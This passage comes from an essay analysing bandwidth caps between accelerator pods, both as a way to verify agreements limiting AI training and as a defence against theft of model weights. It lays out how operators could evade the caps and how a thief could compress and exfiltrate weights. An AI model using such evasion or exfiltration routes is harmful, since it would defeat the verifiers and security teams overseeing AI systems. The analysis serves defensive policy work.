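| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 1 megabit per second | 75 days | About 100 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 8 megabits per second | 9.4 days | About 13 times |
| Lucid Computing | 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | None |

The last column is uncertain because nobody has shown that both savings work together on a model this large. The original DiLoCo experiment matched ordinary training with 500 steps between exchanges, but its model had only 150 million parameters. In a follow-up with 1.1 billion parameters, results were slightly worse at 125 steps and worse still at 500. The largest public runs of this type trained models with about 10 billion parameters, according to Lucid. The hundredfold compression figure comes from fine-tuning,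 which changes a model much less than training from scratch.

Even so, a cap of 1 gigabit per second would make training only about twice as slow for a model that fits in one pod. Without compression, exchanging 810 gigabytes every 500 steps would take 108 minutes, while the steps themselves would take about 52 minutes.

### Models too large for one pod

Lucid's cap is meant for larger models. The brief assumes pods of 72 accelerators, with each pod just large enough to serve a model of 6 trillion parameters, its estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. It considers an adversary who wants to train a model ten times that size. Training takes more memory than inference because the chips must also store gradients and other working data. Training a model with 60 trillion parameters would take about 480 terabytes of memory, and a pod has 30.5, including its slower memory. One copy would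 therefore occupy at least 16 pods.

DiLoCo reduces communication between copies of a model, but not between parts of a single copy. To split one copy across pods, the adversary would probably give each pod a group of layers and pass activations from pod to pod (pipeline parallelism), which needs much less bandwidth than exchanging gradients. In the 2024 calculation, a 1-megabit cap would still limit training to 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, compared with 2.6 million per second in Llama's training. But the calculation was for a model 128 times deeper than Llama. If each token takes 128 times as much computation, the same chips could process only about 20,000 tokens per second without any cap. With compression, the cap would then slow training by a factor of about 16, rather than the 2,000 given in the calculation.

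Lucid adds a second obstacle, a router that sends each incoming request to a random pod. Pods can't contact each other directly, so a message meant for one group of layers usually reaches a pod that holds a different one.

With 16 pods, each token crosses 15 boundaries between pods going forwards and 15 going backwards. If the adversary compresses the activations fourfold, each crossing carries about 8 kilobytes, for a total of 240 kilobytes per token. At 125 megabytes per second, a pod's link can support about 520 tokens per second. Only one message in 16 reaches a pod with the right layers, which leaves about 33 tokens per second. Without the restrictions, the pod's share would be 12,000 tokens per second, so the restrictions would make training about 370 times slower. Lucid gives 350 as a conservative minimum and 1,000 to 10,000 as the more likely range.

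Nobody has built or attacked this design yet. An AI research tool produced the estimates, though the formula is simple enough to check by hand. The most serious weakness Lucid identifies is that an operator could put pods with the same layers behind the same router. Every message would then reach a suitable pod, and the slowdown could fall to about 25-fold. Lucid proposes that an auditor assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. Moving the training data to match the new arrangement would take 30 to 70 hours per pod at the capped speed.

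The brief also claims that the cap and router prevent efficient training across pods when the model fits in one pod. That seems too strong. In DiLoCo, a computer outside the pods can collect each pod's changes, average them and send the result to every pod. Since every pod needs the same data, it doesn't matter much where the router sends each piece. By Lucid's figures, a pod's fast memory can hold the training data for a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters, or about half that with a more conventional method. The design therefore offers little protection against new models of roughly that size or smaller, which could still be dangerous if training methods improve.

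Operators would also have to change how they serve models. Each pod could only receive requests and return answers, so web searches and programs written by the model would have to run outside it. Random routing prevents a pod from keeping its KV cache for the next turn of a conversation. If an agent makes 100 requests with an average of 50,000 tokens of earlier text, the pods have to process 5 million tokens in total, mostly by reprocessing the same text. Lucid allows for this in its bandwidth estimate but leaves the effect on performance to further research.

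### Work that a cap doesn't slow

A cap on bandwidth between pods is designed only to stop an operator from training a large model from scratch across many pods. The operator can still train a smaller model inside one pod, run experiments there, or serve a forbidden model to customers. Measuring only the amount of traffic may not distinguish these activities from permitted inference.

Reinforcement learning also fits under a cap more easily because most of the work is the model attempting tasks. The attempts leave the pod as ordinary text, and another cluster can use them to update the weights. The new weights would take a long time to send back under a strict cap, but they could arrive during one of the periods when the link opens for loading models. Nobody appears to have tested whether an update every 48 hours would be enough for useful training. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement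 learning to future work, along with LoRA, a method that trains only a small fraction of a model's weights and so has much less data to exchange.

Developers could also change how they train models. If most of their resources went to generating high-quality training data with existing models, a cap would not affect most of the work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* raises this possibility and concludes that some such changes could make the limits ineffective.

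### Caps against weight theft

Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes the other use of a cap, which is to guard against the theft of model weights. Weights are so much larger than emails or source code that even an attacker who controls the inference servers can't copy them quickly through a capped link.

Anthropic introduced the bandwidth limits mentioned above when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 rules in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes them as "preliminary egress bandwidth controls". If unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until even an attacker who had compromised much of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. To introduce the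 controls, the company had to learn how data flowed out of its systems, which it found also helped it detect and respond to attacks.

The announcement gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take. According to the full report, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the controls are among more than 100 security measures, which are aimed mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, so they aren't evidence that a cap would stop a state.

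A cap can't be lower than the volume of data the company needs to send customers. The minimum time for a theft is therefore roughly the size of the weights divided by the daily volume of legitimate output. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model and a terabyte of output per day, that is one day. If output grows tenfold and the company raises the cap to match, the minimum falls to 2.4 hours. The company can set much lower limits for administrators' connections and logs, but not for the answers it sells.

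Better compression helps the thief further. Preliminary work by Brown and Mazieka, cited in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggests that an attacker could probably reduce weights to about one bit per parameter. A one-terabyte model with 16 bits per parameter would shrink to 62.5 gigabytes, which the thief could send out in 90 minutes at a terabyte per day. The compressed model would be worse, but the thief could retrain it to recover some of the loss. Retraining is easier for a thief than for someone trying to train a model under a cap between pods, who would have to do it repeatedly during training.

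Compression also weakens the defence based on recomputing answers. Stealing the compressed weights would take an estimated 12.5 days, compared with the earlier estimate of more than 200 days for the uncompressed weights. A company would have to find the compromised server before the theft finished, unless it could reproduce its outputs more exactly.

The company could use compression too. A language model can predict much of an ordinary answer, so the answer may need less than one bit per token instead of 17. If the cap applied to the compressed text, the company could set it much lower, and an answer filled with stolen data would use up far more of the allowance than an ordinary one. In the extreme case, a computer outside the cluster would have the model, the prompt and the seed, and could recreate the whole answer. Only differences from the recreated answer would need to cross the link.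 The cap would then limit the information that the outside computer couldn't recreate, which is the purpose of an interlock with recomputation.

A plain cap is most useful where there is little legitimate output. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities for national security and emergency response that protect models from the most capable states. These facilities would divide their systems into strictly separate parts connected by one-way data links. RAND says proven technology is enough to build them now, but their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use. A very low cap could work for a facility that answers a few thousand questions per day, but not for a public chatbot.

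### When is a cap enough?

A bandwidth cap between pods could be enough for a temporary agreement not to train models much larger than those already in use. The device has a simple job, so it is easier to trust. Lucid Computing suggests that each side install its own limiter, one after the other on the same cable. The slower limiter sets the speed, so neither side can raise the cap alone. Either side's device could still slow or stop the traffic, but it couldn't read customers' messages if the traffic is encrypted. The pods would also need guards and shielding, because a hidden radio link at 500 megabits per second, about the speed of a 5G phone, would bypass a strict cap.

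The bandwidth cap would need regular revision as inference becomes faster and training needs less communication. It would also be easy to remove. That is convenient if both sides later decide that large training runs are safe, but a government leaving the agreement could quickly restore its full training capacity.

Commitments are needed when the agreement depends on which model an operator runs or what it uses the model for. They are also needed to enforce rules on smaller training runs and reinforcement learning, and to find stolen weights hidden in text. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that checking only broad quantities, such as the share of computing power used for training, is not enough to rule out secret development or deployment. Even a cap needs a commitment when it is lifted to load a model. Otherwise, the verifier can't tell whether the file is a permitted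 model or the latest checkpoint of a secret training run. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest checking the weights on a server the verifier trusts before they enter the pod. Comparing hashes, as described earlier, would avoid giving the verifier the weights.

Lucid presents its cap as a first stage, with taps and recomputation to follow. Much of the work carries over, since both stages require the operator to group the chips into pods, close off other cables and accept inspections. The parties could also start hashing the traffic in the first stage, before they agree on how to recompute it. The taps are cheap, and if the operator keeps the data, a later check could cover the months when only the cap was in force. Without those hashes, nobody could reliably find out what the pods did in those months.
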